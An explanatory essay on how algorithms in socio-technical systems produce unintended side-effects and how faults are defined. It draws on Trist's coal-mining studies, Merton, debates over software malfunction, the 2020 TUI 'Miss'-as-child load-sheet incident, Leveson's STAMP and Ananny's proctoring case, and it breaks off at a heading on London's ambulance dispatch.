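# Intended function and undesired side-effects of algorithms in socio-technical systems

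## What an algorithm is for, and what a socio-technical system is

An algorithm is a set of instructions for carrying out a task, precise enough that a person or a machine can follow them without using judgement. Its intended function is what the people who designed or commissioned it wanted it to achieve, and a side-effect is any other outcome of running it. Many algorithms run inside socio-technical systems, in which people and technology work together for a common purpose and the results depend on how the two interact. An ambulance control room, with its software, dispatchers, crews, radios and callers, is one example. In such a system, an algorithm can do exactly what its designers specified and still produce outcomes nobody intended, because people, organisations, markets and other machines act on its output.

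The word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwārizmī, a ninth-century Persian mathematician who set out rules for arithmetic, but computer scientists still have no agreed definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. The best-known attempt, Donald Knuth's from 1973, requires that a procedure stop after finitely many steps, that it have zero or more inputs and outputs, and that each step be unambiguous and simple enough for someone to do with pencil and paper. Knuth's conditions don't include a purpose, but later definitions add one, such as William Rapaport's, which requires the procedure to end with its goal accomplished. Under that definition, a procedure that misses its goal is not an algorithm for that goal, which makes it hard to talk about algorithms going wrong. It is easier to keep Knuth's conditions and treat the purpose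 separately, as something people bring to the procedure.

### A call filter, taken apart

The encyclopedia's running example is a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The intention is the customers' wish to be rid of those calls. The specification states in writing what the software must do: keep a blacklist of numbers associated with call centres, update it every so many days, check each incoming number against it, and refuse any that match. Programmers then choose an algorithm that meets the specification and write it in a programming language. A compiler translates the program into machine instructions, which a phone runs. Each layer is the standard of correctness for the one below.

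For the purposes of finding out what went wrong, four things need to stay apart:

- What the commissioner wanted: fewer annoying calls.
- What the designers specified: refusal of every number on a list.
- What the code does. Suppose a programmer compares only the last seven digits of each number, so that the app also blocks somebody's sister. That is a bug, and anyone who holds the code against the specification can find it.
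- What happens once people use it. Suppose a clinic hires a call centre to remind patients of their appointments. The reminders stop arriving, and patients miss their scans.

Comparing the code with the specification cannot reveal the clinic's problem, because the two match exactly. Comparing the specification with the intention is harder. Mathematicians can verify a program against a formal specification and engineers can test a running machine, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, checking a specification against what clients wanted would require access to their mental states. In practice, somebody has to check what happened to the calls.

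The blacklist is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the actual goal. Software cannot measure how annoying a call is, so it looks up the number instead. This works as long as the listed numbers are the ones that make annoying calls, which is not true in the clinic example. The proxy matters even more in software that learns from data, because much of the specification may be the choice of what to predict or maximise.

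Now suppose the app shows a "suspected nuisance" warning for doubtful numbers, and its update routine blacklists any number that many users decline. The warning makes people decline the call, and the declined calls put the number on the list. This is a feedback loop, because the system's output changes its later input. After a few rounds, the list partly reflects the app's own warnings, so a developer who checked it against users' behaviour would think it more accurate than it is.

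All of this assumes that one can tell a function from a side-effect, and philosophers disagree about how. On the causal theory, a thing's function is whatever it is physically able to do, so an app that started blocking its owner's contacts would have gained a new function, and heating would be one of the functions of a phone that warms up during a long call. On the intentional theory, the function is what the designer or user means the thing to do, so a thing can malfunction or have side-effects. Jeroen de Haas, a philosopher of technology, defends a version of this theory for software in *An intentionalist understanding of software functions* (2026; abstract on PhilPeople). On theories of this kind, the function is the effect on the surroundings that the designer intended. Ordinary talk of side-effects presupposes the intentional theory, but applying it requires deciding whose intention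 counts, and in a large organisation the designer and the commissioner may well have wanted different things.

### The coal mines

The idea of a socio-technical system came from observing what happened when coal-cutting technology went into use. After the Second World War, Britain needed cheap, plentiful coal, but productivity in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent. In 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and brought back news of an unusual seam called the Haighmoor. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls being excited by the news and going to see the seam straight away.

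The Haighmoor was unusual because its miners had recovered a way of working that mechanisation had destroyed. Before mechanisation, small self-managing groups had been responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Longwall mining, in which a large workforce advances along one long face, gave each man one task and left coordination to supervisors, who became coercive. With union support, the Haighmoor miners had returned to self-managing groups that swapped roles and shifts, at a higher level of mechanisation than before. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high.

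*Socio-technical approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, traces the concept of a socio-technical system to a study Trist and Bamforth published in 1951. The study covered conventional longwall coal mining. The regional coal board had stopped the research on the Haighmoor seam and objected to any mention of the seam in print, saying it would raise expectations the board could not meet. The board believed self-managing groups would never work on a longwall.

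In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared figures from two longwall coal faces in County Durham. The faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and had the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On both, the daily cycle ran over three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal by machine, fillers shovelled it on to a conveyor and propped the roof as they went, and pullers moved the conveyor forward for the next round. The "conventional" face divided its 38 men into 14 groups, each with one task and its own pay. The 41 men on the "composite" face formed a single team, rotated among the jobs and shared one pay note equally.

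| | Conventional face | Composite face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | 0.5% at most |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

(The last row already makes allowance for the conventional face's poorer haulage. Without it the figure is 67 percent.)

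The conventional face got into this state because of how management paid the workers. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they concentrated on cutting yards and did not mind leaving some of the coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton, so they concentrated on loading coal and set their roof supports with little thought for the pullers. The pullers in turn left old supports lying in the track of the cutting machine. Management wanted a completed cycle every day but paid for parts of it, using yards and tons as proxies. Workers also had no reason to complain about the mess the previous shift had left, because management paid them extra to clear it up. The researchers called this "the institution of made work" and attributed to it 25 percentage points of the 32 percent of time spent on work outside the cycle.

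The size of these differences is uncertain because there was only one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established only the direction of the effect. The composite team also had a different pay system and self-selected members, so rotation may not explain all of the difference. A second comparison partly addresses this problem, because it used two composite faces in the same pit, with the same pay agreement and self-selected teams. The face where men moved more freely between tasks consistently produced 2 to 3 percent more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled on the more rigid face and did not change on the other. The organisation of the work therefore seems to have mattered apart from the pay, though the gap in output was far smaller than in the first comparison.

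Trist proposed looking for the best match between the social and the technical system, since both output and job satisfaction depend on the fit. Engineers had instead been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, assuming that better conditions or "human relations" could make up for any harm to the workers. Researchers call Trist's principle joint optimisation. It means designing the equipment and the organisation of work together, because perfecting either alone can make the whole worse. A cutting machine's effect on output, for example, depends on how the men around it divide the work and what they are paid for.

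Trist applied the concept to single work groups, whole organisations, and what he called macrosocial systems, which include communities, industries and media. The concept also spread from mining to software. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, describes its use in introducing computer systems and how the harsher economic climate of the 1980s and 1990s affected it. Unlike a coal-face crew, which has fixed members and a shared task, the users of a phone app and the people whose calls it blocks may have no common purpose and no one to complain to.

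### Merton's five causes

Nobody at the Durham pit intended to make work for the next shift. The American sociologist Robert Merton had already asked, in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), why deliberate action so often has results that people did not foresee. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* describes the article as the first and most complete analysis of the subject, and says it identifies five causes of such results.

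Merton's first cause of unanticipated consequences is ignorance. Sometimes the outcome depends on too many interacting circumstances for anyone to work out, and sometimes finding out would take more time than the actor has. The second is error, typically the habit of repeating what worked before without noticing that circumstances have changed. The third is what Merton calls the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow. Fourth, people may act because their basic values require it, without considering the consequences. Merton's example is the Protestant ethic, whose followers worked hard and saved, and so accumulated wealth that gradually eroded their austerity.

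The last cause is prediction itself, because a public forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow more miserable, but the spread of that doctrine encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process. Of the five causes, this one bears most directly on algorithms, because many of them exist to publish predictions that people act on. The call filter's warnings are a small example, except that in their case the prediction confirms itself.

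Merton's title has "unanticipated" where most people now say "unintended". A consequence is unintended if nobody meant it to happen, unanticipated if nobody foresaw it, and undesired if somebody would rather not have it. The warmth of a phone during a long call is unintended, but every engineer anticipates it. An unanticipated result can also be welcome, as when a call filter happens to cut off a gang of fraudsters. Whether a result is undesired depends on whom you ask. The clinic's missed reminders hurt patients, but the app's developer may never hear of them. Economists would call that an externality, a harm to people who are not party to the use of the system. In practice, the distinction that causes the most trouble is between harms that planners failed to foresee and harms that they foresaw and accepted. Some critics object to the phrase "unintended consequences" because it blurs this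 distinction.

### Whether software can malfunction

People take a car to the garage because it squeals, but not because it produces exhaust fumes, even though the fumes are a foreseen, unintended and undesired effect of driving. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) builds a theory of malfunction around contrasts like this one and concludes that, strictly speaking, software hardly malfunctions at all.

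They start from two ways an artefact can go wrong. It dysfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, or does not do it well enough. It misfunctions when it has unintended and undesirable effects, even if it does its job. A camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn its owner is misfunctioning. Not burning people is a constraint on how the camera performs its function. One might object that it is part of the function itself, so the overheating camera fails at its function. Floridi and colleagues answer that the list of things a camera must not do (smoke, smell, interfere with other appliances) is endless, and that a notion of function that included all of them would be useless.

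Both notions are comparative, and the argument depends on what one compares. Philosophers distinguish a type, such as a model of car, from its tokens, the individual cars. A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that fails now and then. If every pen of some model writes badly, the model is badly designed, but the individual pens are not dysfunctioning.

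A side-effect must also be avoidable to count as misfunction. A type of kitchen range sold without a proper heat shield misfunctions because it scorches the floor and other ranges do not. Petrol engines unavoidably produce fumes, so polluting cars do not misfunction. The verdict can change with the available alternatives, and Floridi and colleagues expect pollution to count as misfunction once clean cars are available at comparable cost.

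Applied to software, the argument goes as follows.

1. A token of software is an individual copy of an executable program. All copies of a type carry the same instructions.
2. So no copy can be less reliable than its fellows, unless the hardware is at fault. Software tokens therefore cannot dysfunction.
3. Nor can a copy misfunction on its own, because there are no normal copies to compare it with. In 2008 a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used the same file name as a file that Windows needs for starting up, and thousands of computers would not start. Every copy of the patch had the same flaw.
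4. A whole type can misfunction, but only in comparison with another type that has the same function. If one word processor restarts whenever a user switches from English to Hebrew and indents the text, and a rival program does not, then the first misfunctions. The rival need not exist, as long as one is possible in principle.
5. Whatever else goes wrong is an error of design or specification. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies *x* by *y* and inadvertently writes one that adds them, the program adds correctly. The mistake is the programmer's.

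The first two steps depend largely on the definitions. If dysfunction just means falling short of one's own type, then things that are identical by construction cannot dysfunction, and the result shows less about software than it seems to. The last step, though, has consequences for responsibility. Software has no equivalent of wear and tear for a programmer to blame, and Floridi and colleagues hold that what people call software malfunctions are typically design errors for which only the designer can be deemed responsible.

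De Haas and Houkes (2025) attack that conclusion in *Can't Software Malfunction?*. They observe that it would give software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts have. They argue that it presupposes that software is a self-contained unit and that the engineer, through that unit, has complete control over what the machine does. They reject both presuppositions. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably, so control is never complete. Many people and processes now stand between an engineer's code and a running program, so the unit is not self-contained. The same digital product can therefore perform differently, and badly, without any hardware failure or design error.

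For example, if two phones have identical copies of the call filter and one gets a new version of the operating system that saves battery by suspending background programs, the blacklist on that phone stops updating and the nuisance calls come back. Floridi and colleagues have a partial reply. They consider a faulty compiler and blame the compiler, which is also software with its own designers. But in the phone case there may be nobody to blame, because the operating system saves battery as its designers specified, and the app complied with every rule in force when its developers released it. Insisting that there must have been a design error somewhere makes "design error" another name for a bad outcome. De Haas and Houkes therefore seem to have the stronger argument, at least for software that depends on other people's software, as most software now does.

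If de Haas and Houkes are right, we cannot assume that every failure is a design error, even though that assumption would tell us whom to ask and give designers every reason to be careful. In Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short summary of their paper, they write that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it. This does not excuse a developer who never asked who else rings people from call centres, but somebody has to establish, case by case, what each party could have known and changed.

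Both sides are arguing about software, but the same definitions could be tried on a larger unit, such as a team of Durham miners and its machinery. Unlike two copies of a program, two longwall faces with the same machinery can differ, and one of these worked at 78 percent of its potential while the other reached 95 percent. By the definition, the first was dysfunctioning only if it fell short of what one could justifiably expect. The colliery's managers had come over the years to see its level of performance as natural, and had commended it as a normal, regular producer. At first they did not believe that the way the team was organised could be at fault.

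## How a fault is defined when people are part of the system

Whether a team's organisation can be at fault depends on how a fault is defined. Computer engineers have a strict vocabulary for faults, while researchers on responsibility, designers of factory work, accident analysts and scholars of technology have each proposed a different definition. An aviation incident from 2020 is a good test of these definitions because nobody was hurt and investigators established nearly all of the facts.

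### Thirty-eight women on a load sheet

On 21 July 2020 a Boeing 737 belonging to the holiday airline TUI took off from Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca with 187 passengers, and it was heavier than its pilots believed. Investigators from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in AAIB (2021), traced the discrepancy to the airline's check-in system, which had recently had an upgrade. The system worked out the weight of the passengers from standard figures, 69 kg for a woman and 35 kg for a child, and it classed women with the title "Miss" as children. In the country where the programmers worked, "Miss" is a title for girls, and grown women are "Ms". Thirty-eight women on the flight had the wrong weight, and the load sheet, from which pilots calculate their take-off speeds and thrust, came out 1,244 kg too low. (Thirty-eight times 34 kg is 1,292 kg. The AAIB does not explain the gap.)

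The airline already knew about the problem. On 10 July, on the first flight after the upgrade, a dispatcher and a systems manager had noticed a woman listed as a child, and a check turned up two more. Staff began going through the next day's bookings every day and changing "Miss" to "Ms" by hand. On 17 July the programmers added a routine that made the change automatically, but it only worked on passengers who had not yet checked in. The teams making the manual corrections were off over the following weekend, and online check-in for the Tuesday flight opened early on Monday, before anyone had corrected the bookings. A programmer was also altering the automatic routine that Monday, which may have stopped it working. Three of the airline's aircraft left the UK the next day with wrong load sheets.

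The pilots at Birmingham noticed that the load sheet listed 65 children where the flight plan had 29, and that its take-off weight was 1,606 kg below the plan's. But the commander had seen passengers cancel and change their trips at short notice because of the pandemic, and he thought the number of children high but plausible. With the correct weight, the pilots would have calculated speeds one knot higher and a thrust setting of 88.9 percent instead of 88.3. Their calculation allowed for a five-knot tailwind, however. In calm air the aircraft needed only 88.2 percent, so the AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised safety.

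### The chain from fault to failure

For computer systems, the standard definitions are those of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper that grew out of discussions going back to 1980. A system's function, in their terms, is what people intend it to do. Its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user can be a person or another machine. They then define three words that most people use interchangeably:

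- A failure is the event of service ceasing to be correct, which means that it no longer implements the function.
- An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. The resulting error may spread from one component to the next, and if it reaches the system's boundary, users receive incorrect service. Many errors never get that far, because the program overwrites them or never needs the data they affect. When one does, the failure of the first system is a fault for whatever depends on it, and the chain starts again there. On the Birmingham flight it ran like this:

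1. The fault was the rule that "Miss" means a child. It lay dormant during acceptance testing, because the testers tried no scenarios involving passengers' titles.
2. A woman who used the title checked in and activated the fault. The error was her record, which now showed a child of 35 kg.
3. The system added her record to the others, and the pilots received a load sheet with the wrong weight. At that point the check-in system had failed.
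4. For the cockpit, this failure was an external fault. The pilots entered the weight into their performance software and got speeds and thrust that were slightly too low.
5. There the chain stopped, because the tailwind allowance covered the difference.

The allowance for tailwind helped offset the miscounting of women, though it was not made for that purpose. Avižienis and colleagues call this unintentional redundancy, and observe that it is hard to build a system without any. They also hold that an external fault can harm a system only if the system has an internal vulnerability. In the cockpit, the vulnerability was that a wrong load sheet looked much like a correct but unusual one.

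Avižienis and colleagues deliberately define failure as a departure from the system's intended function rather than from its specification, although a written specification would be simpler to check a program against. They do so because a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. In that case the fault is in the specification, perhaps an omission or an unwarranted assumption. The AAIB does not report whether TUI's specification mentioned titles. If it defined "Miss" as a child, the code met the specification and the specification was at fault; if it did not, a programmer supplied the rule. Under the functional definition, the check-in system failed in both cases, which seems right.

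Every copy of the software had the same rule, so no copy dysfunctioned in Floridi and colleagues' sense of falling short of its type. The rule was not wrong where the programmers lived. It became a fault when the airline used it in Britain, although nobody had changed the code. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a fault is something inside the code. Avižienis and colleagues can accommodate it because they allow for specifications that describe the environment of use incompletely.

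Their scheme treats people mostly as sources of faults. It classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including whether somebody introduced the fault deliberately, maliciously or through incompetence, and counts 31 of the 256 conceivable combinations as likely. Organisations can also be incompetent, and their example is a failed replacement for the American air traffic control system that wasted $1.5 billion. They say that deciding whether a harmful mistake was an accident or incompetence will probably require a board of inquiry or a court.

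However, a definition based on intention can miss some harms. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a system is not safe just because it does what its makers intended, since what they intended may itself harm other people. Avižienis and colleagues list safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, as a separate attribute of a dependable system, but they let each system's specification determine which attributes it needs. A modest harm to outsiders that nobody thought to specify therefore need not count as a failure, and many side-effects of algorithms are harms of this kind.

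Khlaaf also warns that standards define the three words inconsistently. In the vocabulary standard she follows, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes before the fault. "Error" may therefore mean the programmer's mistake in one report and the resulting bad data in another.

### Responsibilities instead of behaviour

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on responsibility and dependable systems, Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury keep engineers' terms but redefine them for systems that include people. They argue that a computer only behaves, so its service can be defined by its behaviour, whereas people act for reasons. Employers often give people goals and leave the method open, and people revise even the goals as events unfold. A pilot, for example, has no functional specification in the sense that a check-in system has one.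 Dobson and colleagues therefore define service in a socio-technical system as the discharge of responsibilities. They define a responsibility as a relation between two roles, one that holds it and one that gave it and can demand an account.

In one example, a hospital computer would not let a ward sister reserve an empty bed for a patient she was expecting, so she didn't tell the system that the bed was empty. If we look only at her behaviour, she left an error in the hospital's records. Looking at her responsibilities as well shows that she met the one she had to her patient at the expense of the one she had to the hospital, which needed an accurate count of its beds.

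Their other hospital example concerns chemotherapy. Consultants had to order the drugs for each session and often forgot, so staff had to cancel the session and send a very ill patient home. To prevent this, a nurse checked the orders the day before. If one was missing, the nurse placed an unsigned order, which the pharmacy replaced with a signed prescription once the consultant was available. If the hospital automated this process, secure software would let only consultants prescribe, making it much harder for a nurse to repair a forgotten order. The software could fully meet its specification and still make the clinic less dependable.

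"Fault" has two meanings when people are involved. A train driver who passes a red signal and causes an accident is at fault in the causal sense, but the blame may lie with the company that failed to train the driver. Dobson and colleagues match each meaning with a kind of responsibility. Causal responsibility is the duty to make something happen or prevent it, while consequential responsibility is the duty to answer for the result, as a government minister answers for departmental mistakes they never heard about. People can delegate causal responsibility, but not normally consequential responsibility.

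At TUI, two teams shared the causal responsibility for correcting the bookings, and over the weekend nobody had it. Dobson and colleagues allow for the finding that no particular individual held the responsibility at the time. The request that check-in staff double-check female passengers was only a recommendation and did not appear in their manual. Consequential responsibility presumably lay with the airline throughout, whoever wrote the code, though the AAIB assigns no blame. By this account, there was a fault in the software and another in how the airline divided up the work after 10 July. The faulty code does not fully explain the Birmingham flight, because everyone concerned already knew what was wrong with the code by then.

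Dobson and colleagues disagree most with the engineers about failure. In computing, they say, the concept requires an unambiguous specification and competent observers who will all agree about a deviation from it. Neither condition holds for people. Judges may legitimately disagree about whether George W. Bush failed as president, for example, and Dobson and colleagues conclude that failure is a kind of judgement rather than a kind of behaviour. This overstates the contrast, since Avižienis and colleagues themselves write that failures can be "subjective and disputable", but human failure is still more open to dispute. Every competent observer would agree that the load sheet was wrong, but they could disagree about whether the commander failed by accepting it. One might say that the commander should have asked the gate about the 36 unexpected children. Another might say that such changes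 were ordinary in July 2020, and that the pilots had discussed the figures before accepting them.

### Variance, and who gets to correct it

The designers of factory work used a third word, "variance", for a deviation from expected norms and standards. It implies neither a culprit nor a broken part. Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* lists the principles that Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, published in 1976. According to one of them, designers should eliminate variances if possible. Otherwise, the group that experiences the problem, rather than a supervisor or another department, should control them as close as possible to where they arise.

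Researchers and staff at a Norwegian paper mill had already turned the idea into a procedure in the 1960s. A group of workers, technicians and supervisors listed the steps by which raw material became paper and looked for the key variances, the ones that significantly affected both production and its costs. They then made a table of which key variances the people on the job could control, and which came from other departments or were passed on to them. On the conventional coal face in Durham, such a table would have shown each shift passing its variances on to the next.

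TUI's variance arose at check-in, where the passenger, who knows she is not a child, or an agent who can see her is best placed to correct it. The airline mostly gave the job to office teams working on lists of the next day's bookings. Under Cherns's principle, trouble was to be expected, because these teams never met the passengers and their working week did not match the flying schedule. Check-in agents could have caught the mistake, but passengers who checked in online might not have met one before reaching the gate.

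Another of Cherns's principles is that information should go first to the people who need it to act. The pilots were the last people who could have stopped the wrong weight from being used, but the AAIB does not mention anyone warning them about the problem with titles. A pilot who knew about the fault would have had reason to question the figure of "65 children".

This definition's weakness is that it depends on what people expect. The commander remarked that differences between expected and actual weights were not uncommon, and recent cancellations had made them even more familiar. When people get used to large deviations, as the Durham colliery's managers had, they may not see a new one as a variance. Variance analysis is good at showing who should deal with a known problem, but it helps less when everyone has stopped noticing the problem.

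### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, describes a batch chemical reactor in England that released its contents into the atmosphere although every part of it was working. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate and the reactor overheated. The computer had worked as its designers had specified. According to the official inquiry, London's ambulance dispatch software also largely worked as specified in October 1992.

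Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, uses the case to argue against explaining accidents as chains of events that start with something breaking, because more reliable components would not have prevented the release. She also argues that such chains have no natural beginning, because one can always add an earlier event. The "root cause" is the event at which investigators stopped looking, and investigators who want to blame somebody tend to stop once they find a person they can blame.

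Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of the whole system. An engineer can judge a valve's reliability by examining the valve alone, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem. Designers, operators, managers and regulators each have to enforce constraints on the level below them, and they need feedback to know whether those constraints are holding. An accident happens when the control structure does not adequately handle a breakdown, an outside disturbance or a bad interaction between working parts. The analyst asks which constraint was violated, who or what was supposed to enforce it, and why enforcement failed.

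For TUI, the constraint is that pilots must not calculate a take-off from a weight far below the real one. The airline required a new load sheet for any last-minute change of more than 500 kg. The discrepancy was more than twice that, but the rule only took effect if somebody noticed it. The control of the software itself also had gaps. The trainers and users who met in February 2020 discussed passengers' titles but not their link to weights. Nobody filed a safety report after 10 July, and the automatic correction could not be applied to passengers who had already checked in. A STAMP analyst would list all of these gaps without needing to pick one.

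The reactor accident shows that accidents don't need a broken component, but it doesn't refute the engineers' chain, because Avižienis and colleagues never required one. They would say that the instruction to freeze the controls was a specification fault, which lay dormant until the oil ran low at the wrong moment. Under both their definition and Leveson's, something was wrong before the accident. But an investigator looking for a specification fault would look at a document, whereas one using STAMP would also look at the people who should have asked what would happen if the controls froze halfway through a change.

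STAMP also has a weakness: it is almost impossible to prove wrong about an accident. If accidents are by definition the result of inadequate control, an analyst will always find some inadequate control. The model's usefulness therefore depends on whether it reveals hazards that other methods miss. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, reports one such comparison, on a system that warns aircraft of impending collisions. She judged a hazard analysis based on STAMP more comprehensive than a high-quality one that the research organisation MITRE had made by tracing possible failures back to their causes. This result is encouraging, although Leveson was evaluating a model she had invented.

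### Whether some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier conclusion from accidents of this kind. He developed what is now called normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises the theory in order to dispute it. Perrow held that two properties make a system prone to accidents. Interactive complexity means that its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, which leaves operators no time to work out what is happening. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident nobody could have foreseen or prevented, and that attempts to make it safer only add complexity. He concluded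 that people should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

Dulac and colleagues accept the two properties but reject the inference. They say that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, meaning extra safety devices and backups, and they think he is right about that one. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Designers can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting every cause, as they do by putting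 lifeboats on ships.

This seems a good answer to the claim that accidents in such systems are inevitable, at least where a simpler design would do the same job, but it is weaker against the worry behind that claim. Dulac and colleagues concede that organisations build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and run more efficiently, and that how much risk to accept is a moral and political question. Perrow could reply that organisations will keep accepting too much risk.

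The TUI flight had only one of Perrow's two properties, complex interactions. Hardly anyone would expect a passenger's title to affect a jet engine's thrust. But the system was loosely coupled, so the incident was still avoidable after the fault was discovered on 10 July. Staff had eleven days before the flight and could correct bookings by hand, and the take-off calculation had some margin for error.

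### How widely to draw the system

All of these definitions assume that somebody has already decided what the system includes. *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (Ananny, 2022) focuses on that decision. Mike Ananny, who teaches communication at the University of Southern California, argues that people construct algorithmic errors rather than discover them, because what counts as the error depends on how much of the world they include in the system. He does not distinguish "error" from "failure" or "mistake", and he supports his claim with a case from his own university.

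During the pandemic the university used software that monitored students through their cameras while they sat examinations at home and flagged movements that might indicate cheating. Ananny served on a task force that examined whether the software treated students of colour differently. The task force confirmed that the face detection had a higher error rate for dark-skinned students, so the fault seemed to be in the face detector. The vendor promised an update, but the university would not be able to have it independently checked. The vendor also suggested that these students light their faces from the front and keep their heads still.

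But the software also required a silent room with nobody walking past, and the task force suspected that poorer students were less likely to have one. If the system includes students' homes, that requirement is an error too. If it includes the lecturers who investigate flagged students, the error may be in how they would react to a supposedly neutral program that kept flagging the same groups. Ananny goes further and attributes the need for automated supervision to the university's decision to run large classes with as little labour as possible, for the money. Smaller classes or an honour code would have removed that need.

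The university stopped using the program, mainly on the grounds that it was unreliable, but kept its plagiarism detector and large classes. Ananny reports that the task force found no evidence of harm or discrimination. He calls the task force's work a relatively responsible precaution, but thinks the remedy was narrow because the diagnosis was. If the fault is unreliability, a reliable version of the same surveillance would be acceptable.

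Ananny also mentions that TUI said it would calculate weights from passengers' ages in future, and he asks what other assumptions about gender are built into ordinary business software. If the system is only the check-in program, the fault is a wrong entry in a table. If the system includes the conventions behind the program, the fault is using a woman's title as evidence of her age, and correcting "Miss" to "Ms" only gets the right answer from the same bad evidence. The wider diagnosis is better here because its remedy, using ages, does not depend on what anyone thinks "Miss" means. A wider diagnosis is harder to defend when it blames class sizes for the proctoring problem. Smaller classes would have solved that problem, but so would many other changes, and the case for small classes has little to do with face detection.

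Ananny proposes that an error becomes a public problem when people cannot opt out of the system, when the error has consequences they share, and when fixing it takes collective action. This test helps decide which errors the public should care about, but it assumes that somebody has already called them errors.

### Whether anything can count as a fault

If failure is a judgement and analysts can draw the system's boundaries as widely as they like, it seems anything can be a fault. Someone could blame the wrong load sheets on English etiquette, the pandemic or package holidays. People can also use the same freedom to avoid calling something a fault. Dobson and colleagues mention the politician who fought for funding for a new system and needs people to judge it a success, even if that means changing the criteria.

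One reply is that a stricter definition would still require judgement. If we counted only departures from a written specification as faults, we would agree that there was no fault at the chemical reactor, which is plainly wrong. Somebody would also have to judge whether the specification was adequate. Even in the engineers' scheme, a fault is the cause that somebody has "adjudged or hypothesized".

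Leveson responds by separating the facts from their interpretation. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had received clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and one of them typed "R" into the flight computer. That was the code for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. These events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations for the sequence, including a pilot who didn't verify the course, a chart that used "R" for Rozo when the computer did not, poor training, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is plausible and fully explains the sequence. She recommends recording all of them, because the choice of a single explanation may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

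Leveson had tried something similar on eight aerospace accidents, with a model that put the events on one level and the explanations on others. She reports that the separation made it easier to assess the explanations and to notice omissions and biases, but gave little help in choosing which events and conditions to include. So the reply works only in part, since it stops people from passing off an interpretation as a fact but leaves open how far to look.

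The first of two further restrictions is that a condition can be a fault only if the outcome would have been different, or at least less likely, without it. The Birmingham load sheet also used a standard weight for 35 bags and measured weights for the other 150, which the commander noticed too. But the rules allowed this, the measured weights were close to the standard one, and the women's recorded weights would still have been 34 kg too low. The mix of bag weights was therefore not a fault, however widely one draws the system.

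The causal test still allows package holidays to count as a fault, because there would have been no flight without them. The second restriction comes from Dobson and colleagues' idea that a responsibility always connects two roles. Anyone who calls something a fault should be able to name who had, or ought to have had, the job of preventing it, and who could have given them that job. For example, the airline could have assigned someone to correct bookings on a Sunday, but nobody could have made a check-in supervisor responsible for preventing the pandemic. People will still disagree about who ought to have had a responsibility, as they often do after accidents, but they can argue about it with evidence about roles, knowledge and resources.

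How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on why someone wants to identify the fault. TUI wanted to prevent another wrong load sheet, so it could act on several diagnoses at once. Its staff checked titles every day, compared the results with the booked passenger loads, reminded ground handlers to watch for adult women listed as children, and wrote the check into a formal procedure. A court that has to decide who pays cannot leave the diagnosis open, and neither can a researcher who wants to count faults across hundreds of incidents. They have to define the boundary of the system and the standard of correct service before they start, because otherwise a change in the number of faults may only reflect a change in how broadly investigators searched.

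## London's ambulance dispatch system, 1992

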